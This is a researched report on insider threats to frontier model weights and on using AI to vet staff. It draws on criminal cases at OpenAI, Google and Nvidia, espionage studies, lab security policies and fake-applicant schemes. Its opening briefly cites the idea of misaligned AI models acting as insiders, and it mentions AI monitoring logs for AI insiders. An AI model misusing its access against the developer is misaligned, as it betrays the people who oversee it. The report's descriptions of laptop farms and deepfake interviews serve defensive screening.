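# Using AI tools to screen people with access to frontier model weights

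## What is being proposed, and who can reach the weights?

AI screening of staff means using AI tools to help judge which people an organisation can trust with its most sensitive assets. At the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, those assets include the model weights, which are files of numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Probably a few hundred to a few thousand people can reach such files through their work, some at the AI labs and some at compute providers, the companies that own or run the data centres. Any of them could in principle pass the files to a foreign government, sell them to a competitor or post them online. Screening covers every assessment an employer uses to decide whether a person gets or keeps access. Employers have long done it by hand, and the dispute is over how much of it, if any, AI should do.

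An insider is a person who uses legitimate access to harm the organisation, knowingly or under someone else's direction. The US government's definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers authorised access used "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, so it includes an engineer tricked by a foreign service as well as one paid by it. The paper also argues that AI models can be insiders, but the screening discussed here applies only to people.

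### What weights are and why a copy is worth stealing

A modern AI model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights repeatedly until the calculation gives good answers, and their final values determine how the model behaves. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that a frontier model needs terabytes (trillions of bytes) of storage and expected that figure to grow.

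Training a model costs far more than using it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. Both models are now old, but the difference in cost explains why someone might want to steal weights. A thief needs only hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of the calculation), not the training data, the training run or the research behind them. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

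A developer also loses control over a stolen copy. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, pointed out that a lab's customer monitoring doesn't cover someone who runs the model independently, and that a little further training can remove the guardrails. In *Security*, a talk on data-centre protection, Thiergart (2025) rated this loss of control as much worse than the loss of intellectual property. The developer can't recall the copy either. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

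A lab can keep its weights in a few places, which makes them easier to defend. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the know-how behind them sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. Locking down a server doesn't stop a researcher from sharing what they remember, so the case for measures aimed at people is somewhat stronger where know-how is at stake than where only the weights are.

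### The people with access

Researchers need the weights for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and for studying a model's inner workings, though much of their work needs only the model's answers. Infrastructure engineers run the clusters on which models train and move the weight files between them. Security staff administer the encryption keys and the logs, which puts them in a good position to hide a theft as well as to catch one. Executives may have no technical access but still be able to order somebody to grant it. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the hiring of counter-insider specialists in Silicon Valley, states that security teams have no veto and that about 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive.

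Some people with access do not work for the lab. Contractors may hold accounts on its systems, cloud administrators at the compute provider manage the machines that store the weights, and data-centre technicians handle the hardware. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, notes that the commercial protections built into AI chips do not account for physical attacks. It proposes that only people in the highest of five clearance tiers may enter the protected rooms without an escort, that two such people must always be present, and that one of them must accompany every vendor. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, add a newer group, the outside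 evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities and sometimes ask for full access. A lab that screens its own employees has therefore covered only some of the people with access, and depends on contracts for the rest.

Most people who work with a frontier model send and receive text through an interface and never handle the files that contain its weights. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for evaluators, which can also be used to describe staff access. At the lowest level, a person sees only the model's outputs. At the middle level, the person also sees some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune the model. Only the highest level includes the full weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026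 through a contractor's access. People who reach a model this way can misuse it for as long as the access lasts, but they do not hold a copy of it.

The number of people who need the deepest level of access depends partly on engineering choices. RAND argues that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, so a lab can have people work through a copy-resistant interface instead. The size of the file also makes theft easier to catch, because two terabytes take nearly four and a half hours to pass through a connection of one gigabit per second, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. Practice has lagged behind, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access, which determines how many would have to be screened. Some held that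 weights cannot be secure unless authorised access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight theft usually borrow RAND's scale, SL1 to SL5, which grades protection by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
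| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
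| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the attackers at its level. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach. Insiders first appear at SL3, alongside criminal gangs, because RAND expects a robust defence against either to take a similar investment. SL3 fits a disgruntled employee who acts alone. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to place, because they combine an insider's access with the planning and money of an SL4 or SL5 attacker.

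Estimates of the labs' security levels are informal. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos incident, puts them at roughly SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, the highest level, that includes personnel security.

### Four kinds of screening

Pressure to scrutinize staff more closely grew in the autumn of 2026, after someone found a recording device behind a television in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers were calling for tighter controls on what employees can access.

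The more developed proposals screen people more thoroughly the more access they have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in an online law and security journal, proposes checking most foreign employees only against immigration status and official watch lists. It would add a check of foreign contacts for those who query unreleased models, and reserve the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues sort every position at a lab into five tiers on the same principle. A US presidential order tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and offer help that includes personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary.

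Human investigators could do all of this without AI, given enough of them. What an AI tool adds depends on the kind of screening.

Before a person gets access, a background check verifies their identity, history, records and ties. The task force's draft would base this check on a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modelled on the form that applicants for US security clearance fill in. A language model can read far more material than an investigator has time for, such as court files, company registers and publications in several languages, and find contradictions with what the applicant wrote. It can also mistakenly attach a stranger's record to an applicant with the same name.

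Psychometric tests and lie detection are meant to find things that no record contains. A psychometric test is a standardised measure of personality, attitudes or ability. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* proposes that labs screen new hires for "dark personality traits", including deceitfulness and emotional coldness. Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend lie detection in addition to checks on a person's social life and finances. An AI tool used for either purpose infers traits or lies from a person's writing or voice, so the person need not sit a test and may not know they have been assessed.

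Continuous vetting automatically repeats the check of outside records for people who already have access. People who were solvent and content when hired may not be three years later. The draft standard would have labs rescreen staff every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, with further checks in between. An AI tool can read new entries as they arrive, check whether they concern the right person, and distinguish serious entries, such as an arrest for fraud, from minor ones, such as a parking fine.

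Behaviour monitoring covers what staff do on company systems and premises, rather than outside records. Huxiu describes three common types of monitoring software. One collects security logs from across the company, another checks for sensitive data leaving it, and a third looks for sudden changes in a person's habits. These systems can produce more alerts than analysts can read, so AI ranks them. Language models can now also read the messages and documents that triggered the alerts.

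In each case it matters whether the tool advises a human or makes the decision itself. OpenAI reportedly has a tool that advises. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security team feeds a news article about internal matters into a model with access to staff messages, email and documents. The model suggests which files or channels contained the information and who could open them, and people then choose what to do. A tool that decides would lock an engineer's account by itself once a score passed some threshold. The distinction is less clear in practice. If a tool ranks 500 employees and the analysts only have time for the top 20, it has in effect cleared the other 480, and an analyst who sees a score without the evidence behind it can do little except agree.

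### How to measure a screen

Suppose that 1,000 people have access to the weights and 10 of them are real insiders. The base rate, the share of real insiders among everyone screened, is then 1 per cent. This figure was chosen to make the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate for any lab. A tool flags 8 of the 10 insiders and 99 of the 990 innocent people, or 107 people in total. Its sensitivity, the share of real insiders that it flags, is 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people that it flags, is 10 per cent. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are real insiders, is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5 per cent. More than nine in ten of the people it flags are therefore innocent, even though it classifies most insiders and most innocent people correctly.

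Psychologists more often report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between a test score and the outcome it should predict. It runs from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one, and is about 0.23 for the flags in the example. For a graded score, the coefficient alone isn't enough to work out how many people a lab would wrongly suspect, because that also depends on the cut-off the lab chooses for treating someone as a suspect. A lower cut-off catches more insiders but also flags more innocent people.

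### The arguments in outline

The argument for AI screening starts with the size of the loss from a leak, which can't be undone. Even a modest reduction in the chance of theft could therefore be worth considerable expense and inconvenience. Labs already judge whom to trust, often with few investigators and little information, and Thiergart considers US government clearance too slow for the industry to rely on. AI tools could ask everyone the same questions, continue monitoring people after they are hired, and direct investigators to the cases that most need them. They might also make blunt rules, such as excluding foreign staff, less tempting. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of 2023, and argues for judging individuals by their contacts and conduct instead. If AI makes such individual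 assessment practical, it could protect the careers of foreign staff as well as the weights.

Opponents argue that malicious insiders are so rare that most of the people a tool flags may be honest, and a wrong flag can end someone's career. A tool also has few known cases of weight theft to learn from, and a state-backed spy can prepare a clean record and behave normally until they act. Even the task force's draft calls private vetting inherently limited. Constant inspection may also drive away the researchers a lab most needs, and software that traces a thief can trace a whistleblower just as well. Opponents think the money would do more good if spent on measures that don't require guessing who is disloyal: interfaces that prevent copying, cuts to the number of people with access, and two-person control, in which a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action.

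## How do insiders come to steal or spy?

Some insiders take a job in order to steal. Others decide to steal later, because an outsider recruits them or they notice an opportunity. A background check can only find what exists on the day of the check, so if most insiders decide to steal after they are hired, a lab that focuses on vetting applicants will miss most of them.

Two criminal cases at AI companies give some idea of how insiders come to steal or spy. One ended in a conviction, and the other has not yet gone to trial.

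### The recording device at OpenAI

The bugging case that led to calls for tighter controls in the autumn of 2026 so far rests on allegations. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* that his LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta. According to the criminal complaint, as outlined in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September 2026. It was plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco and concealed with toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

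Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to join the meetings there. A still from 5 October, five days after the discovery, shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI's own staff found the device, and the complaint uses camera footage to tie it to Alfozan. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, prosecutors accuse him of using his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder, make it start when someone speaks, listen live through a browser and encrypt the memory card. If so, monitoring staff accounts and work laptops would probably have missed this research. Even if the chatbot was OpenAI's own, the company would have had to look through a customer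 account in his wife's name to find it.

The evidence for the alleged foreign connection comes mostly from a memo in which prosecutors argued for keeping Alfozan in jail. The memo describes frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*). According to the memo, this person told Alfozan about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. He allegedly answered that he would stay until the shares in his pay package vested. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, with items such as finding an apartment and a job for his wife. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when he was due to start parental leave.

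Much of this would also fit an engineer who planned to take a good job at home. The recorder is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't by itself show who was meant to hear the recordings. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged espionage, but have said that more serious charges could follow. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in that room could have picked up research results, product plans and dealings with government, so the case bears more directly on protecting know-how than on protecting weights.

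Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk and questioned the Saudi consulate's offer to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The judge remarked that the case did not at that point involve a "spy story", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors filed a motion to return him to custody, which they planned to argue on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, and prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

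### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding is better established, because a jury has heard it. Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the US indictment, he began copying confidential material in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection by Google's software for spotting sensitive data leaving the company.

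Over about a year he took more than 1,000 files. They described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The files did not include model weights. Documents like these are also much smaller than a frontier model, so Google could not detect the theft by looking for the kind of slow transfer that might expose someone copying terabytes.

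A few weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent roughly five months in China from October 2022, partly to raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company and was running it. He still worked for Google and had not told it about either role. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, and wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure.

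In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work at Google and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google did not search his past network activity until the end of the month, when it learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. The search revealed what he had taken, about 19 months after the first upload. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States, so he appeared to be working there while he was in China.

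In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is trade secret theft that the thief intends or knows will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of ten years, and each espionage count carries a maximum of fifteen.

Ding's case gives fairly good support to some kinds of AI screening but little to others. Nothing on the public record suggests that a check in 2019 would have found anything. Four years later, he was running a company in China and promoting it to investors. A language model that reads Chinese company registers and event programmes might have found that months before Google did, if it could tell him apart from other people with the same name. Comparing badge records with his login locations might also have worked, with little need for AI. Google's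 existing tools eventually detected an upload, but the investigation stopped too soon.

### Allegations about an executive

Both men were engineers, well below the people who ran their companies. In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Nvidia investigating CEO Jensen Huang over reported links to accused Chinese spy* (Viviani, 2026) says the investigation followed reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The reports concern his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that she had extensive contact with China's main spy agency, and a CBS News report that the FBI is investigating whether she broke the US law on registering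 as a foreign agent. The Commerce and Justice Departments are separately investigating Megaspeed. In his Senate testimony on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive denied ever giving her "sensitive or confidential information" and said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. An approach by a foreign service, if there was one, would not make him an insider. But the affair suggests that a foreign service could try to reach an executive through private life, where a company's security staff rarely look and may not dare to ask. In most companies, the board would have to order such an inquiry into a chief executive. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company has created the post of vice president of global intelligence.

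### What studies of known insiders found

A few prominent cases can't show how insiders usually start stealing or spying. The best-known British study of this question is the *CPNI Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), which collected more than 120 cases from the public and private sectors. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which ran the study, was then the government body that advised British organisations on protective security.

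The person had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access in only 6 per cent of those cases. In 76 per cent, the insider acted on their own initiative after being hired, and outsiders had recruited most of the rest. Turning away every applicant with bad intentions would therefore have prevented only about seven of the 120 cases.

Money was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases and ideology in 20 per cent. A wish for recognition and loyalty to friends, family or country accounted for 14 per cent each, and revenge for 6 per cent. Most of the insiders were permanent staff, not contractors. The study also found weaknesses in the employers, such as poor management, little use of audit records and departments that did not share what they knew about a person.

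These percentages are an imperfect guide to AI labs. The British sample covered many kinds of organisation, and 42 per cent of the cases involved what the researchers called process corruption, the improper alteration of an internal procedure or system, often for gain. Someone who falsifies payments has little in common with someone who copies weights for a foreign state. A state also has much more reason to place a person inside a frontier lab than inside an ordinary company, and some people now apply for jobs under false identities. Infiltrators could well account for more than 6 per cent of insider cases at labs, though nobody has the data to say how much more.

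The American research concentrates on spying. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US defence research group, has compiled public information on American spies in a series of reports. The most recent, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people. Many were government staff with security clearances, but Herbig went beyond classic espionage to include leaks, breaches of export controls and economic espionage, the crime of which the jury convicted Ding.

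An earlier report in the series, Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), covered 173 people. About two-thirds of those who began spying after 1990 had volunteered, approaching a foreign government or group first. Some 80 per cent of the post-1990 group received no payment, which weakens the traditional vetting assumption that debt or sudden wealth will give a spy away. They were also more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties, and divided loyalties had become a more common motive. That gives an employer a reason to ask about foreign ties, although the overwhelming majority of people with relatives, friends or former colleagues abroad never spy.

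The two bodies of research agree that most known insiders were not plants. Both also suggest that insiders initiate the theft or spying more often than outside recruiters do. If so, warning staff about suspicious approaches on LinkedIn will do only limited good, and employers have to notice changes in the staff themselves.

### The critical path

Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers set out a widely used account of that change in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In their model, risk builds up through four kinds of factor.

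The first factor is predisposition, meaning characteristics a person brings to the job, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty in getting on with others, some psychiatric problems or contacts who pose a risk. The second is stress, which may be personal, professional or financial, such as a divorce, a missed promotion or a debt. A vulnerable person under stress may then begin to show the third factor, concerning behaviour, which includes quarrels at work, breaches of security rules and unexplained travel. The last factor is a poor response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or make matters worse by reacting too harshly, for instance by dismissing the person abruptly without considering what they might do next.

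The order of the stages matters when designing a screen. A background check or psychometric test looks for predispositions, which are common, and most people who have them go through their whole career without harming anyone. Continuous vetting can pick up some stressors. Behaviour monitoring looks for the third stage, which is closer to the act, so the signs are stronger but there is less time to intervene. No screening tool covers the fourth stage, because it concerns what managers do with the information.

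Ding's case fits only half of the model. The public record shows no clear predisposition and no obvious stressor, and the start-up's offer looks more like an opportunity than a strain. But there was plenty of concerning behaviour. In December 2023 Google accepted a signed statement from him and did not examine his older activity for another three weeks, which is close to the weak investigation that Shaw and Sellers describe. The allegations against Alfozan also concern a job offer and ties to another country, with no sign of a grievance. A model built around troubled employees may work badly for ambitious engineers with good prospects elsewhere.

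A more basic limitation of all this research is that the samples contain only people who were caught, or at least identified. They leave out a careful insider who copied a file once and never came under suspicion, or an infiltrator who was never exposed. Volunteers may be over-represented among known spies, because someone who contacts a foreign embassy without training is easier to catch than someone whom a professional service has recruited and coached. The 6 per cent figure for infiltrators could be too low for the same reason.

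Hindsight also makes warning signs look stronger than they were. Once someone has been arrested, investigators go through years of their messages, finances and friendships, a search that would turn up something odd in nearly anybody's life. In an earlier PERSEREC report covering 150 spies, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) found that roughly a quarter had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. Without knowing how many honest colleagues went through similar crises over the same months, an employer cannot tell from this figure whether to be more suspicious of someone who is getting divorced, or by how much.

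The table applies the same hindsight to the three cases. Its last column lists what a tool could have seen, whether or not anyone would have recognised its importance at the time, so it makes screening look more useful than it may have been.

| Case | Signs before hiring | Signs after hiring | Screening that could have seen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI (allegations; awaiting trial) | Contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, if it began before July 2025 | Attempts to recruit him; plans to move to Riyadh; repeated presence near a room where he had no meetings | Background check or later vetting, if he disclosed the contact; behaviour monitoring for his movements in the office |
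| Ding, Google (convicted) | None on the public record | Uploads to a personal account; long stays in China; an undisclosed company; a colleague using his badge | Behaviour monitoring for the uploads and badge; continuous vetting for the company |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (under investigation; denies passing on secrets) | Not applicable, as he co-founded the company | Undisclosed relationship with a former executive of a customer | Continuous vetting ordered by the board, probably only if he disclosed the relationship |

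## What screening do AI labs and compute providers do now?

AI labs publish little about how they vet staff, partly because an infiltrator could prepare for a known procedure. Most of what is public comes from safety policies, job adverts, press reports and one stock-market filing. The labs are hiring investigators, closing off parts of their offices and logging more of what staff do. They have disclosed almost nothing about how many applicants fail vetting or how many insiders the monitoring has caught.

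### What the labs disclose

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into the labs' defences. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but did not explain what the vetting examines. It has also recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In the filing that preceded its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join. The statement about past applicants is a factual claim, although companies also list many hypothetical risks in these filings.

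In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. It keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. It also has the leak-tracing version of ChatGPT described earlier, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after leak investigations. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Physical barriers like these reduce the number of people a lab has to trust, but do not help it judge whether the people with access are trustworthy.

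### Counterintelligence hiring

Recruitment is the clearest sign of change. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's figure rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 people in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

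OpenAI has advertised for a senior global security investigator. According to Huxiu, applicants need at least eight years' experience, a US government security clearance and the ability to write complex searches of security logs. The investigator runs cases that can last for months, using logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and also checks suppliers. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience in a similar but more junior role.

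The hiring figures probably overstate how many people monitor staff. Anthropic is also advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, mainly to track outside hacking groups, and Revelio's category seems broad enough to include such jobs. Even so, the labs are struggling to hire. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk consultancy, told Reuters that there are too few people with relevant experience to meet demand. That shortage is a reason to use AI tools to sort through records, although people still have to investigate what the tools find.

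### The insiders that safety policies leave out

Anthropic's main security standard, ASL-3, applies to models that could substantially help people build chemical or biological weapons. The company aims to protect these models' weights against most attackers, including criminal hackers and corporate spies. In its February 2026 risk report, however, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from that aim.

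Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. A junior engineer with a standing account on such a system would count. The exclusion therefore covers nearly everyone who could copy the weights in the course of their job, and these are the people a lab has most reason to screen.

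Until May 2025, the exclusion applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) online policy history. A revision that month extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next risk report, notes that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope and that Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet defend against them.

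Anthropic still has measures that would hinder an insider. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and software searches the company's logs for anomalies. In 2024 Anthropic also described non-binding plans for several levels of staff clearance, an insider-threat programme and fake model weights that would expose anyone who tried to open them. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the current measures are, because Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten security controls listed in the August report without identifying which six.

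Anthropic plans to go further for models that could replace its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July describes plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. Among the labs' published plans, this one comes closest to AI screening of staff, though Anthropic describes its safety roadmap as a set of public goals, not hard commitments.

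In the same document, Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Once models reach that level, a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard on its own.

In 2025, other labs' frameworks covered insiders in less detail. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched its recommended protections to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND expects protection against insiders to start at SL3. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* stated that the company's security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical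 model information, but did not make clear whether that included a motivated employee. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* relied on restricting its most dangerous models to a small group of experts. A small group is easier to screen, but Meta did not explain how it would choose the members.

### Applicants with false identities

North Korea's government places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money. The workers apply under stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the worker's company laptop and keeps it running at home so that the worker can control it from abroad. The accomplice often keeps dozens of these laptops, in what investigators call a laptop farm.

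In June 2025, the US Department of Justice announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one scheme, participants used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. One of the workers gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The following month, a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

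An ordinary background check can miss an applicant who uses someone else's identity, because the records it finds are real. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024) describes how this happened to KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security. KnowBe4 interviewed a software engineer four times by video, compared his face with the photo on his application and ran a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

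In a thorough identity check, the applicant first photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for altered text, a substituted photo or an incorrect layout. Reading the chip in a modern passport gives stronger evidence, because the issuing government signs the data cryptographically and a forger cannot reproduce the signature. The applicant then appears on live video. Software compares the face with the document and looks for signs of a recording or a synthetic face, sometimes by prompting the applicant to turn sideways. It should also confirm that the video comes from a camera, not from a program feeding in prepared footage.

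Next, the employer contacts referees using phone numbers it has found itself, since an impostor can supply a friend's number. It also checks for technical signs of fraud, such as an applicant hiding their location or the same phone number appearing in several applications. After hiring, the company can check whether the laptop went to the employee's real address and whether anyone has installed remote-control software on it. AI is useful for comparing faces and documents, and for spotting connections between hundreds of applications handled by different recruiters.

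Fake video has become easy to make. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *False Face* (2025) that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had created a live synthetic face for job interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Chandra and colleagues, tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from genuine material, their scores were 50 per cent lower for video and 48 per cent lower for audio than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The clips came mostly from social media, not job interviews, and both fakes and detectors have changed since, so the results are better evidence of how detectors handle unfamiliar fakes than of how any current product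 performs.

For access to weights, a lab can more simply require each person to bring their passport to an office before they receive a laptop or an account. This is a modest burden for a group of a few thousand at most, and it prevents anyone from using a synthetic face, without the need for a detector. It would not stop someone who applies under their own name, as Ding and Alfozan appear to have done.

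### Contractors and cloud staff

A lab's own vetting often covers only its employees. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models with bioweapon filters switched off, through the platforms where contractors rate answers. They could not reach the weights. The outside vendors that supplied these workers were responsible for vetting them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later acknowledged many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable weapon-makers it plans for. In the Mythos Preview breach of April 2026, contractors for data-labelling vendors also gained access, by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but that the model had been accessible for about two weeks.

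Labs also depend on compute providers to vet the providers' own technicians and administrators. An administrator who never enters the data centre can still change the software on its servers or decide who else may log in.

The large cloud companies describe their vetting in general terms. Amazon Web Services says it runs criminal background checks where the law allows, and that their depth depends on the job and the level of access. Google says it verifies education and past employment, contacts referees and, for some jobs, checks criminal and credit records. Microsoft repeats its background check every two years for staff who work on its US government cloud. These checks would catch a false CV or a conviction, but are much less likely to catch an employee with a clean record who has agreed to help a foreign intelligence service.

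Cloud companies can also reduce how much a lab has to trust their staff. Amazon says its employees have no way to log in to servers built to its Nitro design or read customer data from their memory. If this is true, a lab has fewer cloud administrators to worry about, but it still has to consider technicians and the people who maintain Nitro.

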